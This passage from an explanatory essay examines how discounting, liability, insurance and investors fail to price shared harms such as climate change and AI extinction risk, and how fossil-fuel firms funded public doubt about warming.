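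The choice of discount rate can decide whether a particular cut in emissions is worth making. In Barrage and Nordhaus's model, a tonne emitted in 2025 does $571 of harm at a discount rate of 1%, $207 at 2% and $37 at 5%. Abatement that costs $50 a tonne is therefore worth its cost at the two lower rates but not at 5%. Their preferred rate, which starts at 4.5% and declines over time, gives $78 under current policies, so they too would want the maker in the example to abate. But the maker would lose money by abating alone at any of these rates, because even at $571 a tonne, its million owners would together receive about 7 cents of the benefit from each tonne.

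### Extinction

Extinction would leave nobody to sue, collect insurance or switch to another supplier. Investors who foresaw it couldn't profit by betting against the responsible company, because nobody would be left to pay them. A company that cared only about profit would therefore treat extinction as no worse than bankruptcy. Suppose such a company is worth $1 trillion, and a new project carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. The company's own expected loss is $10 billion, so the project is attractive if it is expected to bring in more than that. A tax or safety standard can still influence the decision, because it applies before the disaster.

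James Miller, an economist with a doctorate from the University of Chicago who wrote a free-market textbook, thinks that supporters of free markets should accept an exception here. His 2024 essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* starts with a noisy bakery, whose neighbours can negotiate with it. If the bakery pollutes a whole city, there are too many victims to negotiate, but the city government can step in. Pollution that spreads around the world requires cooperation between countries, which is much harder to arrange. Politicians may ignore harm that arrives after they leave office, and acting is harder still if experts disagree about whether the pollution is harmful. In Miller's view, the existential risk from AI combines all these difficulties with the prospect of trillions of dollars in profit.

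He concludes that competition could keep AI developers working towards a disaster that all of them foresaw, even if each would give up a good deal of wealth to make it less likely. A company that slowed down would expect a rival to overtake it, and an employee who resigned would expect to be replaced. The point about employees applies less to chief executives, who control budgets and can redirect a company's research.

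Miller addresses people who already believe that smarter-than-human AI would pose a significant existential risk. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible could accept his economics and still oppose any restriction. For those who do believe in it, he is right that their support for markets gives them no reason to expect protection, because the usual case for markets assumes that sellers bear the costs of what they do. It is harder to say what should replace the market, since his doubts about politicians apply to regulation too. Coase would want to compare regulation with the market.

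The most natural reply to Miller is that the owners of AI companies would die too, but that might lead them to pay for only some of the precautions that are worthwhile for the world. As a rough example, suppose a precaution lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. US agencies typically value a reduction of that size in one person's risk of death at $100 or a little more. If a developer has a million shareholders who each value their safety at $100, together they would accept spending up to $100 million on the precaution. If everyone else in the world valued theirs at only $10, it would be worth about $80 billion to them. The shareholders would not accept a cost of $1 billion, even though the world would gain 80 times that amount.

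Because there are few frontier developers, they might do better by bargaining with one another. Suppose five of them, each with a million different shareholders, could each take a precaution of this kind for $300 million. None would do so alone, because its own shareholders would get only $100 million of safety. If all five agreed to act, each company's shareholders would get $500 million of safety for their $300 million. Coase's reasoning therefore does apply to some precautions that no developer would take alone. But the five would still reject precautions costing $1 billion each, because the other 8 billion people take no part in the bargaining.

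Miller suggests letting AI companies collude to slow the race, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid. But any developer that broke the agreement would save $300 million, while its own shareholders would lose safety worth only $100 million to them, so the companies would need a way to detect and punish cheating. Miller also warns that companies allowed to collude could become dangerously powerful.

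## Courts, insurers and investors as substitutes for a price

Besides agreements among rivals, another way to contain a shared harm without a regulator is to make each firm pay for the damage it does to outsiders, as a tax would. A court can order the firm to compensate its victims, a liability insurer can charge it in advance for that risk, and investors can mark down its shares when they expect either cost. If this worked for CO2, the maker of the $100 product would expect to pay close to $80 a unit for polluting, and no official would have to set the amount.

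### Liability

The legal economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when firms know more about their risks than regulators do, because it lets firms choose their own precautions. Regulation works better when a firm could escape a lawsuit, or couldn't pay for all the harm it might do.

Emitters of CO2 have mostly escaped liability, because a plaintiff must usually show that a particular defendant caused the injury. Climate researchers can now supply part of that proof. They run climate models with and without human emissions and compare how often an event such as a severe heatwave occurs. If warming has turned a once-in-100-years heatwave into a once-in-20-years one, it accounts for four-fifths of the present risk. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), Christopher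 Callahan and Justin Mankin estimated individual companies' shares of the damage by simulating the climate without one producer's emissions, including those from the fuel its customers burned. They estimated that Chevron's emissions caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of heat-related economic losses from 1991 to 2020.

A court could charge each company for its share of the harm. California's Supreme Court allowed something similar in 1980, when women injured by a drug their mothers had taken could no longer tell which manufacturer had made the pills. The court let them claim from several manufacturers in proportion to market share. With oil, a court would also have to decide how much of the blame belongs to the drivers and power stations that burned it. A former state attorney general objects in National Law Review's *Democrats Promised Cheaper Energy. Their Lawyers Are Working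 on the Opposite* that judges lack the resources to weigh climate science and that activists developed attribution research for use in court. The second objection is a good reason to check the research methods, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

A firm may also be too small to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a drilling company with $10 million in assets runs a 1% risk of a $1 billion spill, and could eliminate the risk for $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million, so the precaution is worth ten times its cost. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $100,000, and it does better by taking the risk. The precaution would save the company money only if its assets exceeded $100 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that firms in this position take too little care and engage too readily in dangerous activities. They also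 have little reason to buy liability insurance, which would mostly protect their victims.

Liability worked better in the Texas oil and gas industry once a common rule ensured that producers could pay for the damage they caused. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied what happened when the state began requiring producers to post a bond against the cost of environmental damage. About 6% of producers soon left the market, mostly small firms with poor environmental records, and pollution problems fell sharply across the industry.

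### Boulder's lawsuit

The leading American test of climate liability began in April 2018, when the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon Mobil and the oil company Suncor. Boulder wants the companies to share the cost of fighting wildfires, controlling floods, managing drought and repairing buildings. It alleges that they sold fossil fuels at levels they knew would alter the climate, while hiding the danger. The claims, set out in the Colorado Supreme Court's *County Commissioners of Boulder County v. Suncor Energy USA, Inc* (2025), include nuisance, unjust enrichment, conspiracy, and trespass by floodwater, fire and hail. Boulder does not ask the court to limit emissions or stop anyone from drilling.

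After failing to move the case to federal court, the companies argued that federal law barred it. Pollution that crossed state lines used to fall under federal common law, the rules developed by federal judges. In 2011, in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut*, the US Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced those rules for CO2 from power stations. The companies say interstate emissions are still a federal matter, so state law can't apply to them. In May 2025 Colorado's court disagreed by five votes to two. It reasoned that because the Act had displaced the judges' rules, the remaining question was whether the Act itself blocked state claims, and it found that the Act did not. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the dissenters thought the interstate part of the suit could proceed only if the Act authorised it, and that federal control of foreign affairs ruled out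 the international part.

In March 2026, Maryland's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of suits by Baltimore, Annapolis and Anne Arundel County against 26 oil and gas companies. The local governments said they were suing over deceptive marketing. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Maryland Shuts Down Climate-Change Litigation*, the court decided that their real target was global emissions and held that the claims failed under both federal and Maryland law. It read the Clean Air Act as permitting liability only under the law of the state where the pollution originates. That rule might work for a factory just across the border, but the CO2 that warms Maryland comes from every state and country.

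The US Supreme Court heard Boulder's case on 5 October 2026. Kannon Shanmugam, representing the companies, warned that 90,000 municipalities could bring similar suits and make energy policy through jury awards, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. The Trump administration supported the companies. Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, replied that states have always provided remedies for injuries within their borders, and that Congress could step in if it objected. Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly said that the Court's precedents make interstate pollution a federal matter. Justice Elena Kagan compared the case to the state suits against tobacco and opioid companies, which courts had allowed. Chief Justice John Roberts asked how many similar suits would work in practice, but also how this one differed from other far-reaching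 cases that state courts hear.

The justices may not settle any of this. They asked both sides to address whether the Court has jurisdiction, since it can normally review only final judgments from state courts, and Colorado's ruling lets the case continue. According to Legal Planet, a blog by law professors, the Court also can't hear the appeal unless Boulder was eligible to sue in federal court, which requires injuries traceable to these companies. The difficulty of proving causation could therefore help Boulder by getting the appeal dismissed. Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself, so a 4–4 tie is possible, and that would also let the suit proceed. A broad ruling for the companies would end several dozen similar cases. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026 and has until the summer of 2027.

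Even a victory for Boulder would put only a partial price on emissions. Russell told the justices that under his deception theory, the companies could keep selling as much fuel as properly informed customers would buy. A company that had misled nobody would owe nothing under that theory, though its fuel did the same damage. Boulder's claims about production go further but are more vulnerable to the argument that states can't regulate global emissions. Eight years after Boulder sued, no case of this kind had reached trial, according to Legal Planet. Damages for past emissions can't undo them, and they deter new emissions only if companies expect to pay for those too.

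### The campaign for immunity

The oil industry has also asked politicians to end the suits. In 2025 the American Petroleum Institute (API), its main US lobby, and the oil company ConocoPhillips lobbied Congress on draft legislation to limit climate liability. Sixteen Republican state attorneys general asked the Justice Department for a "liability shield". In 2026 the API said a top priority was to block what it called abusive climate lawsuits, according to Mother Jones' *GOP Lawmakers Are Pushing “Alarming” Bills to Shield Big Oil* (2026).

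Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Harriet Hageman introduced the Stop Climate Shakedowns Act that April. It would dismiss pending climate suits, block new ones and void state "climate superfund" laws, which charge large fossil-fuel companies for the damage from past emissions. It resembles a 2005 law that has shielded gun makers from most suits over shootings. Cruz argues that meritless suits destroy jobs and raise petrol and electricity prices. The House Judiciary Committee scheduled a session on the bill for 16 September, but WAMC's *Shielding fossil fuel companies from liability* (2026) reported in October that it was still in committee. Congress had not passed it by late November. Climate groups feared that Republicans would attach it to other legislation before the new Congress began in January, according to IBTimes UK's *Republican Bill Would Dismiss Existing Climate Lawsuits Against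 Oil Giants*.

The industry has had more success in the states. Utah and Tennessee have passed their own immunity laws (Common Dreams, *Climate Defenders Warn GOP Immunity Bill Puts 'Big Oil Above the Law'*, 2026). Two federal courts have struck down New York's climate superfund law, according to *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026).

The companies reasonably complain that juries in thousands of towns are a poor way to make energy policy. A national carbon price would be more predictable and would cover every emitter. In 2017 ExxonMobil joined a group whose plan proposed, roughly, a carbon tax in return for an end to climate suits. The 2026 bill would grant the immunity without the tax. The effort companies have put into it suggests that they see liability as a serious threat, but also that they may find it cheaper to change the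 law than to cut emissions.

### Insurance

Liability insurance can turn a rare, enormous bill into a yearly premium. An insurer that might have to pay for a company's accidents has a reason to inspect the company's equipment and charge less if the company is careful. American insurers were doing this for steam boilers in the 1860s. But an insurer will charge for a harm only if the policy covers it and courts might hold the customer liable. In October 2024, Hawaii's Supreme Court ruled that an insurer didn't have to defend the fuel distributor Aloha Petroleum against climate suits, because the policy excluded pollution and the court counted greenhouse gases as pollutants.

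Insurers also struggle with risks that strike many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 houses each have a 1% chance a year of burning down, at a cost of $300,000. If the fires are independent, about 100 houses will burn in an average year, for a loss of $30 million, and almost never more than 140. Premiums of a little over $3,000, plus a modest reserve, will cover them. Now suppose that all the houses stand in one valley, and a wildfire destroys them all once a century. The average loss is still $30 million a year, but the insurer needs access to $3 billion. If investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must collect another $150 million a year, and the premium rises to about $18,000.

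Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, can spread the risks of regional disasters around the world because a Californian wildfire rarely coincides with a Japanese earthquake. They can't do the same for a catastrophe that affects every country.

Climate change has made property insurance more expensive and harder to find. Benjamin Keys and Philip Mulder, in *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk* (2024), found that average US home premiums rose by 33% between 2020 and 2023, and that the extra charge for living in a disaster-prone area had grown. State Farm stopped accepting new home-insurance applications in California in 2023, and in 2024 said it would drop about 72,000 policies there. State limits on premium increases contributed to both decisions. Many owners turned to the FAIR Plan, California's insurer of last resort, which had to collect $1 billion from private insurers after the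 Los Angeles fires of January 2025.

Higher premiums encourage people to clear brush or build somewhere safer, but the people paying them are mostly the victims of warming. An oil company's costs don't rise when a homeowner's premium does. A proposed class action in Washington State seeks to make oil companies pay for the increase in premiums. The court paused the case because of Suncor's appeal, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future*.

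AI insurance could reach the responsible company more directly, since developers and the businesses that use their models buy liability cover themselves. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can handle one large claim, but thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

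Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than promised. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with safety standards and audits, much as the boiler insurers did. This could make customer-service agents and similar products more reliable, but it is unlikely to do much about catastrophes, because the sums insured are too small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. By comparison, David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion.

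### Investors

An investor who expects a company to face lawsuits or carbon taxes will pay less for its shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. Large funds have another reason to care about emissions. Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, and one of them plans an oil project that will earn $10 billion but cost the others $30 billion in climate damage. The fund would gain $500 million and lose $1.5 billion, so it should want the project stopped, though the oil company's other shareholders might not. But the fund would count only the damage to listed companies, and it would pay the whole cost of any campaign against the project while rival funds shared the benefit.

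Financial companies tried to overcome this free-riding with joint commitments. In 2021 banks, insurers and asset managers with about $130 trillion in assets joined the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, a group of alliances whose members promised to align their business with net-zero emissions by 2050. Republican politicians accused them of breaking antitrust law. The insurers' alliance lost more than half its members in 2023 and closed the next year. The six largest US banks left the banking alliance between December 2024 and January 2025, and it shut down in October 2025. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left the asset managers' alliance in January 2025, and the alliance then suspended its work and later dropped the explicit 2050 target from its commitment. The alliances had asked members to turn down profitable business that outsiders could still take, and could not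 bind anyone who left.

Economists disagree about how far share prices reflect climate risk. Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk, in *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?* (2021), found that US companies with higher emissions earned higher returns, which is what we would expect if investors demand compensation for the risk. Jitendra Aswani and colleagues, in *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?* (2024), traced this result largely to emissions figures that data vendors had estimated, and found no such link for emissions per dollar of sales. Johannes Stroebel and Jeffrey Wurgler surveyed 861 finance academics, professionals and officials in 2021, and far more thought that prices understated climate risk than overstated it.

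Even an accurate share price reflects only the harm that a company itself will suffer, as a study of German utilities by Suphi Sen and Marie-Theres von Schickfus (2020) shows. Investors did not lower their valuations of the companies over a plan to close coal plants until it seemed that the government might not compensate them. The cost that the owners expected to bear had risen, although the plants' emissions had stayed the same.

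Investors also need information. In November 2026 a federal appeals court blocked a California law requiring large companies to report their climate-related financial risks, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements*. The court also blocked a requirement to report emissions from suppliers and customers, which for an oil company include those from burning the fuel it sells. Companies must still report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy.

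Investors couldn't profit from foreseeing extinction, and their fear of it wouldn't lower the responsible company's share price more than any other company's. A 1% chance that an AI developer will cause extinction should make the developer's shares worth about 1% less, but it should do the same to a bakery's shares. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that fear of extinction would raise interest rates instead, because people who doubt they will be alive to spend their savings want a higher return for lending. In the discounting formula, the risk adds to δ. Borrowing would become more expensive for everyone, including companies that have nothing to do with AI.

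Investors can more easily single out one company when they price the risk of a lesser disaster. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic that killed millions, stock markets would survive, and shareholders might expect courts to bankrupt the developer. The discount they apply to its shares beforehand would then depend on how far the law holds it liable.

### Which AI harms a court could reach

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the maker was careless. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though courts can presume either when the technology makes proof excessively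 difficult.

The United States relies mainly on ordinary state law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for her design claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Since that month, a California law has barred defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

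Courts are best placed to deal with harms like these, where the victim is known and the company has a record of the conversation. They can also award large sums when a harm is widespread but traceable. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated books. It is harder to hold a developer liable for attacks by users, because the developer can argue that the attacker was the real cause, and the victim may never learn which model the attacker used. If the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are public, the developer may have no logs to hand over.

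Even a developer worth $1 trillion could not pay for the largest harms. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked a catastrophe too large to compensate. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm and a one-in-ten chance of a related accident that causes $1 million of harm. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million. Punitive damages of $100 million after the smaller accident would make the developer's expected punitive payment $10 million as well.

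This would give developers a financial reason to prevent disasters that no court could compensate. It would work only if a smaller accident happened first and a judge or jury could estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. American courts might not allow it, because the award in this example is 100 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times or more would be constitutional.

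## What oil companies knew and how public doubt was produced

Courts, insurers and investors can put a price on a danger only if they know about it, and voters will demand a common rule only if they believe the danger is real. An industry that causes a shared harm can therefore profit by making people doubt it. Fossil-fuel companies and their allies spread such doubt for decades, and their own documents show much of how they did it.

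### Exxon's projections

In 2015 journalists uncovered internal papers showing that Exxon's scientists had been warning managers about global warming since 1977. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tested the accuracy of those scientists' projections. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company employees. Twelve of these, seven memos from 1977 to 1985 and five published papers from 1985 to 2003, contained a total of 16 projections of future temperatures. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with outside academics, and took the other four from other researchers.

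The first test compared the projected warming per decade with the warming that followed. A projection passed if the difference was within the margin of statistical error. A good climate model can fail this test if its assumptions about future emissions are wrong, so the second test compared the warming per unit of radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. Some graphs showed several emissions scenarios, so the results were also counted with each graph or table included only once. On that count, ten of 12 passed the first test and nine passed the second.

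Supran and his co-authors also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with that of a forecast of no warming. If the no-warming forecast is wrong by 0.8°C and the projection by 0.2°C, the score is 75%. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, against 69% for 18 academic and government projections from the same era. The average warming predicted was 0.20°C per decade in Exxon's projections and 0.19°C in the independent ones.

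Exxon's public statements were very different from its scientists' findings. A 1988 internal memo recommended emphasising the uncertainty in the science. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". Exxon's scientists had estimated in the early 1980s that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, reported detecting it in 1995. Yet in 2004 the company still said that scientific uncertainty limited its ability to determine the human role in climate change.

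ExxonMobil replied in 2023 that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong, and that its critics had recast well-intended internal debates as a disinformation campaign. It also pointed to a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge cleared it of misleading investors. That case concerned how the company accounted for the future cost of climate rules, and didn't settle whether it had misled the public about the science. In 2020 a company executive had objected that an earlier study by Supran and Oreskes conflated Exxon with Mobil, a separate company until 1999, which had placed many of the advertisements they criticised. Supran and Oreskes answered with further documents showing that both companies had promoted doubt and that the merged company continued to do so. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran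 called the 2023 results the "nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's claim to have been falsely accused.

Supran and Oreskes have given expert help to some of the governments suing the industry, which is a reason to check their methods, but they used standard accuracy tests that climate scientists apply to their own models. The company's defence could explain a single cautious memo, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of advertisements and speeches that contradicted its scientists' findings. The company's knowledge was mostly not secret, though the phrase "Exxon knew" can suggest that it was. Its scientists published some of their best projections, and academics and governments knew about as much. The company misled the public by making people less sure than the experts were.

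The American Petroleum Institute heard about the problem even earlier. In 1954, scientists at the California Institute of Technology told it that fossil fuels had probably raised the amount of CO2 in the air by about 5% in a century, according to the historian Benjamin Franta's *Early oil industry knowledge of CO2 and global warming* (2018). At an event for the industry's centenary in 1959, the physicist Edward Teller warned that a 10% rise in CO2 would be enough to melt the ice caps and flood New York. CO2 has since risen by about a third, and New York has not been submerged. So the industry knew of a serious hypothesis in the 1950s, but it couldn't have had a reliable forecast like the one Exxon had by the early 1980s.

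### The Global Climate Coalition

In *Advocating inaction* (2022), the sociologist Robert Brulle used tax records, press reports, testimony, interviews and internal papers to reconstruct how the Global Climate Coalition produced doubt. It was the first and largest American business coalition against mandatory emissions cuts. The National Association of Manufacturers set it up in June 1989, a year after the climate scientist James Hansen's testimony to Congress alarmed industry. Within two years it grew from 16 member organisations to 79. Utilities and coal, steel and rail companies made up about 45% of its members on average. Oil and gas companies made up only 15%, though the American Petroleum Institute represented all the major ones.

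Member companies funded the coalition through dues, which ranged from $2,500 to $10,000 per company in 1994. The coalition recorded spending $8.3 million from 1994 to 2001. It also commissioned economic studies. The first, in July 1989, estimated that cutting emissions by 20% by 2000 would raise the cost of power by 20% for industry and 15% for households. Another, in 1998, estimated that an international treaty would cost a family of four $2,700. Paul Bernstein, an economist who worked on several of these studies, later acknowledged that they had deliberately not examined the full cost of doing nothing. Leaving out that cost can make even an accurate estimate misleading. For example, someone who hears that avoiding a tonne of CO2 costs $50, but not that the tonne does $200 of harm, will think the cut is a waste of money.

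The coalition also wanted its message to come from people with no obvious stake in the issue. At a press conference it held in 1992, two well-known critics of climate science, Patrick Michaels and Fred Singer, said there was essentially no scientific evidence for global warming. The next year it hired the public relations firm of E. Bruce Harrison, who had developed the chemical industry's attack on *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. Harrison's plan included finding outside experts to support the coalition's claims and placing articles in newspapers. Brulle couldn't establish whether the coalition paid sceptical scientists, though an archive holds Singer's application for such funding.

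Think tanks supplied many of the other outside voices. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*, a review of the research, reports that 130 of the 141 books promoting environmental scepticism between 1972 and 2005 had links to conservative think tanks, and describes how industry funded such groups through affiliated foundations. An American Petroleum Institute plan leaked in 1998 proposed recruiting sympathetic scientists and offering grants for advocacy. Some sceptics had no such backing. Claire Parkinson, a NASA climatologist quoted in *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism*, said people assume scientists outside the mainstream have been bought by the oil industry, but "that's not always true".

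Journalists helped spread the doubt, often by trying to be fair. If a reporter quotes one scientist who speaks for nearly all the others and one critic who speaks for a handful, readers may conclude that the experts are evenly split. *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's study of climate coverage in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002, found that about half the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were causing warming and the view that nature could explain it.

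In December 1995 the IPCC concluded that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". That month, according to Brulle, the coalition's own scientists told it in a memo that almost all the sceptics' scientific arguments were false. The coalition continued to argue that the science was too uncertain to justify mandatory cuts. It also joined an attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the IPCC's key chapter, whom critics accused of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons. The IPCC's chair rebutted the charge, governments endorsed the report, and one IPCC official called the attack "totally ineffective".

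The coalition did better with arguments about money and fairness. In September 1997 it helped to launch a $13 million advertising campaign against the proposed Kyoto Protocol, which would require only rich countries to cut emissions. The slogan was "It's not global and it won't work", and the advertisements warned of higher petrol prices. These arguments could persuade even people who accepted the science of warming. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and the coalition dissolved soon after President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001.

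While the coalition existed, the US government passed no effective limit on carbon emissions, though Brulle cautions that many other factors also played a part. Harrison wrote that the coalition had succeeded, but a public relations firm has a strong incentive to call its own campaign a success.

### Why rivals paid for doubt together

An oil company had nothing to gain by warning drivers about CO2, because its own petrol did the same damage as its rivals'. A carmaker with a good crash-test rating, by contrast, can gain by warning buyers about crashes. Makers of solar panels might have gained from a warning about CO2, but in the 1990s they were tiny.

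Doubt about warming is a public good within the fossil-fuel industry. If it delays a carbon price, every company that sells fossil fuels benefits, whether or not it paid for the campaign. Each company is therefore tempted to free-ride, but it still has far more reason to fund doubt than to cut emissions, which mostly benefits people outside the industry. Suppose a rule would cost the industry $1 billion a year in profit, and a $10 million campaign has a 10% chance of delaying the rule by a year. The industry's expected gain is $100 million. A company with a fifth of the industry would expect to gain $20 million, so it would be willing to pay for the whole campaign alone. A company with 2% would expect to gain $2 million, which is less than the campaign costs but ten times the company's proportionate share of the bill.

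A trade association makes it easier for competitors to share the cost of campaigning against a government policy, and US antitrust law generally allows them to campaign together. Some companies still free-rode. BP left the Global Climate Coalition in October 1996, and most of the large oil and car companies followed over the next few years, under pressure from shareholders and campaigners. The companies that left still benefited from any delay that the remaining members won. When the coalition tried to raise money for another campaign in 1998, most members declined to pay because they thought the Senate would block the Kyoto Protocol without their help.

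### A model of manufactured doubt

The economists Yann Bramoullé and Caroline Orset worked out how much doubt an industry should buy if it cares only about profit. In the model that Bramoullé and Orset (2015) set out in *Manufacturing Doubt*, pollution is either harmful or harmless, and scientists believe it is harmful with probability p. The industry can pay for m reports stating that it is harmless. Citizens mistake these for independent science and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The probability they give to harm becomes

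q = p / (p + (1 − p)λ^m)

where λ, which is greater than 1, measures how informative people think each report is. If they assume that a report is right two times in three, λ is 2, and each report halves the odds they give to harm. The government sets whatever limit on emissions would be best if the citizens were right. As q falls, the limit loosens.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first unit of emissions is worth 10 to the industry and each further unit is worth steadily less, so that the industry would emit 10 units without regulation. If the pollution is harmful, the damage from each further unit rises from zero at the same rate. The government's limit is then 10/(1 + q). Suppose also that scientists are 80% sure of harm, λ is 2 and each report costs 2.

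| Reports bought | Citizens' belief in harm | Emissions limit | Gain to industry before costs | Cost of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 6.0 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 3 | 33% | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6 |

Buying three reports is worthwhile for the industry even though buying one isn't, because a single report barely reduces a confident public's belief, and each report has more effect once people are less sure. The industry ends up only about 0.8 better off, while the expected damage from its pollution rises by about 10. If scientists were 95% sure, no number of reports would be worth buying. In Bramoullé and Orset's own example, the industry holds public belief at 30% until scientists are 97% sure, then stops abruptly, and public belief jumps to match the scientists'.

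In the published version of their paper (2018), Bramoullé and Orset add that, under a condition they identify, an industry produces more doubt when it faces an emissions tax than when it faces a direct limit. One likely reason is that firms also pay tax on the emissions they don't cut, so they have more to gain from weakening it. If so, companies have more reason to fight the carbon price that economists favour than to fight a direct limit.

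The model's prediction of a sudden halt fits only part of the record. By 1997 the coalition was relying mainly on economic arguments, and large members were leaving. But in 2013 ExxonMobil's next chief executive, Rex Tillerson, was still citing uncertainty about what drives the climate, even though scientific agreement was overwhelming. In the model, all citizens are equally easy to persuade, but a real campaign can target people who already distrust scientists or dislike regulation. Continuing to target them may benefit companies long after everyone else has made up their minds.

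### Whether the doubt changed opinion

Showing that companies paid for doubt is much easier than measuring what it achieved. In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, Yale sociologist Farrell (2015) compared contrarian organisations that received corporate money with those that did not. Farrell used a computer to sort 40,785 texts from 1993 to 2013 by topic, and mapped the links among the organisations that wrote them. The funded groups' messages were more coordinated. They also increasingly emphasised certain themes, such as the idea that climate change is a natural cycle, according to the World Economic Forum (2015).

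These patterns don't prove that the money changed what the groups wrote. A company may choose to fund groups that already say what it likes, and a well-organised group may be better at both raising money and coordinating its messages. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* describes the earlier findings as correlations, and its own attempt to link funding with particular claims used only 14 observations. Farrell's texts show what organisations published, but this could affect public opinion only if people heard about it.

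In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), Sander van der Linden and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to see different messages so they could isolate each message's effect. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming raised their estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. A misleading petition that claimed thousands of scientists disagreed lowered estimates by about 9 points when people saw it alone, and it cancelled almost all the gain when they saw both messages. When people also received a detailed warning about the petition beforehand, about 13 points of the gain remained.

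Later results on such warnings were less encouraging. Tobia Spampatti and colleagues (2023) tested six ways of protecting people in 12 countries from climate disinformation. Real examples of disinformation lowered belief in climate change by about 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect, and the protective messages did almost nothing to prevent this. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2022) found that reading accurate science coverage made Americans' beliefs more accurate, but the improvement soon faded, and sceptical opinion articles could reverse it.

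So messages that cast doubt can change minds, at least for a while. But the effect of one message in a survey could be larger or smaller than that of a campaign people hear for 20 years while also hearing from the news, friends and political leaders. No experiment can show whether the United States would have ratified the Kyoto Protocol without the Global Climate Coalition in the 1990s.

Party politics is a rival explanation for public doubt. In 1997 about half of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, in *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), found that politicians featured much more prominently in US climate coverage than organised sceptics did. They argue that many Republicans became sceptical partly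 in reaction to the Democrats calling for action. If so, opinion might have split along party lines even without the industry's money.

Costs also affected support for climate policy. Brulle and two colleagues studied US opinion from 2002 to 2010 and found that concern about climate change depended strongly on what political leaders said and on the state of the economy. Voters who accept the science may still oppose a rule that raises their heating bills. Europeans were generally less sceptical than Americans, yet the price of a permit in the European Union's carbon market stayed below 10 euros for most of the 2010s.

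These explanations overlap, since companies can influence voters through politicians. Harrison's 1995 plan for the coalition focused on key members of Congress and recruited business leaders in their districts. Some of the opposition also came from a sincere ideological movement. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) traces part of it to an older hostility to government regulation, which companies could fund but did not create. Industry money probably made the doubt louder, better organised and longer-lasting. The evidence doesn't show how much sooner the United States would have acted without that money.

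### The Energy Department's report

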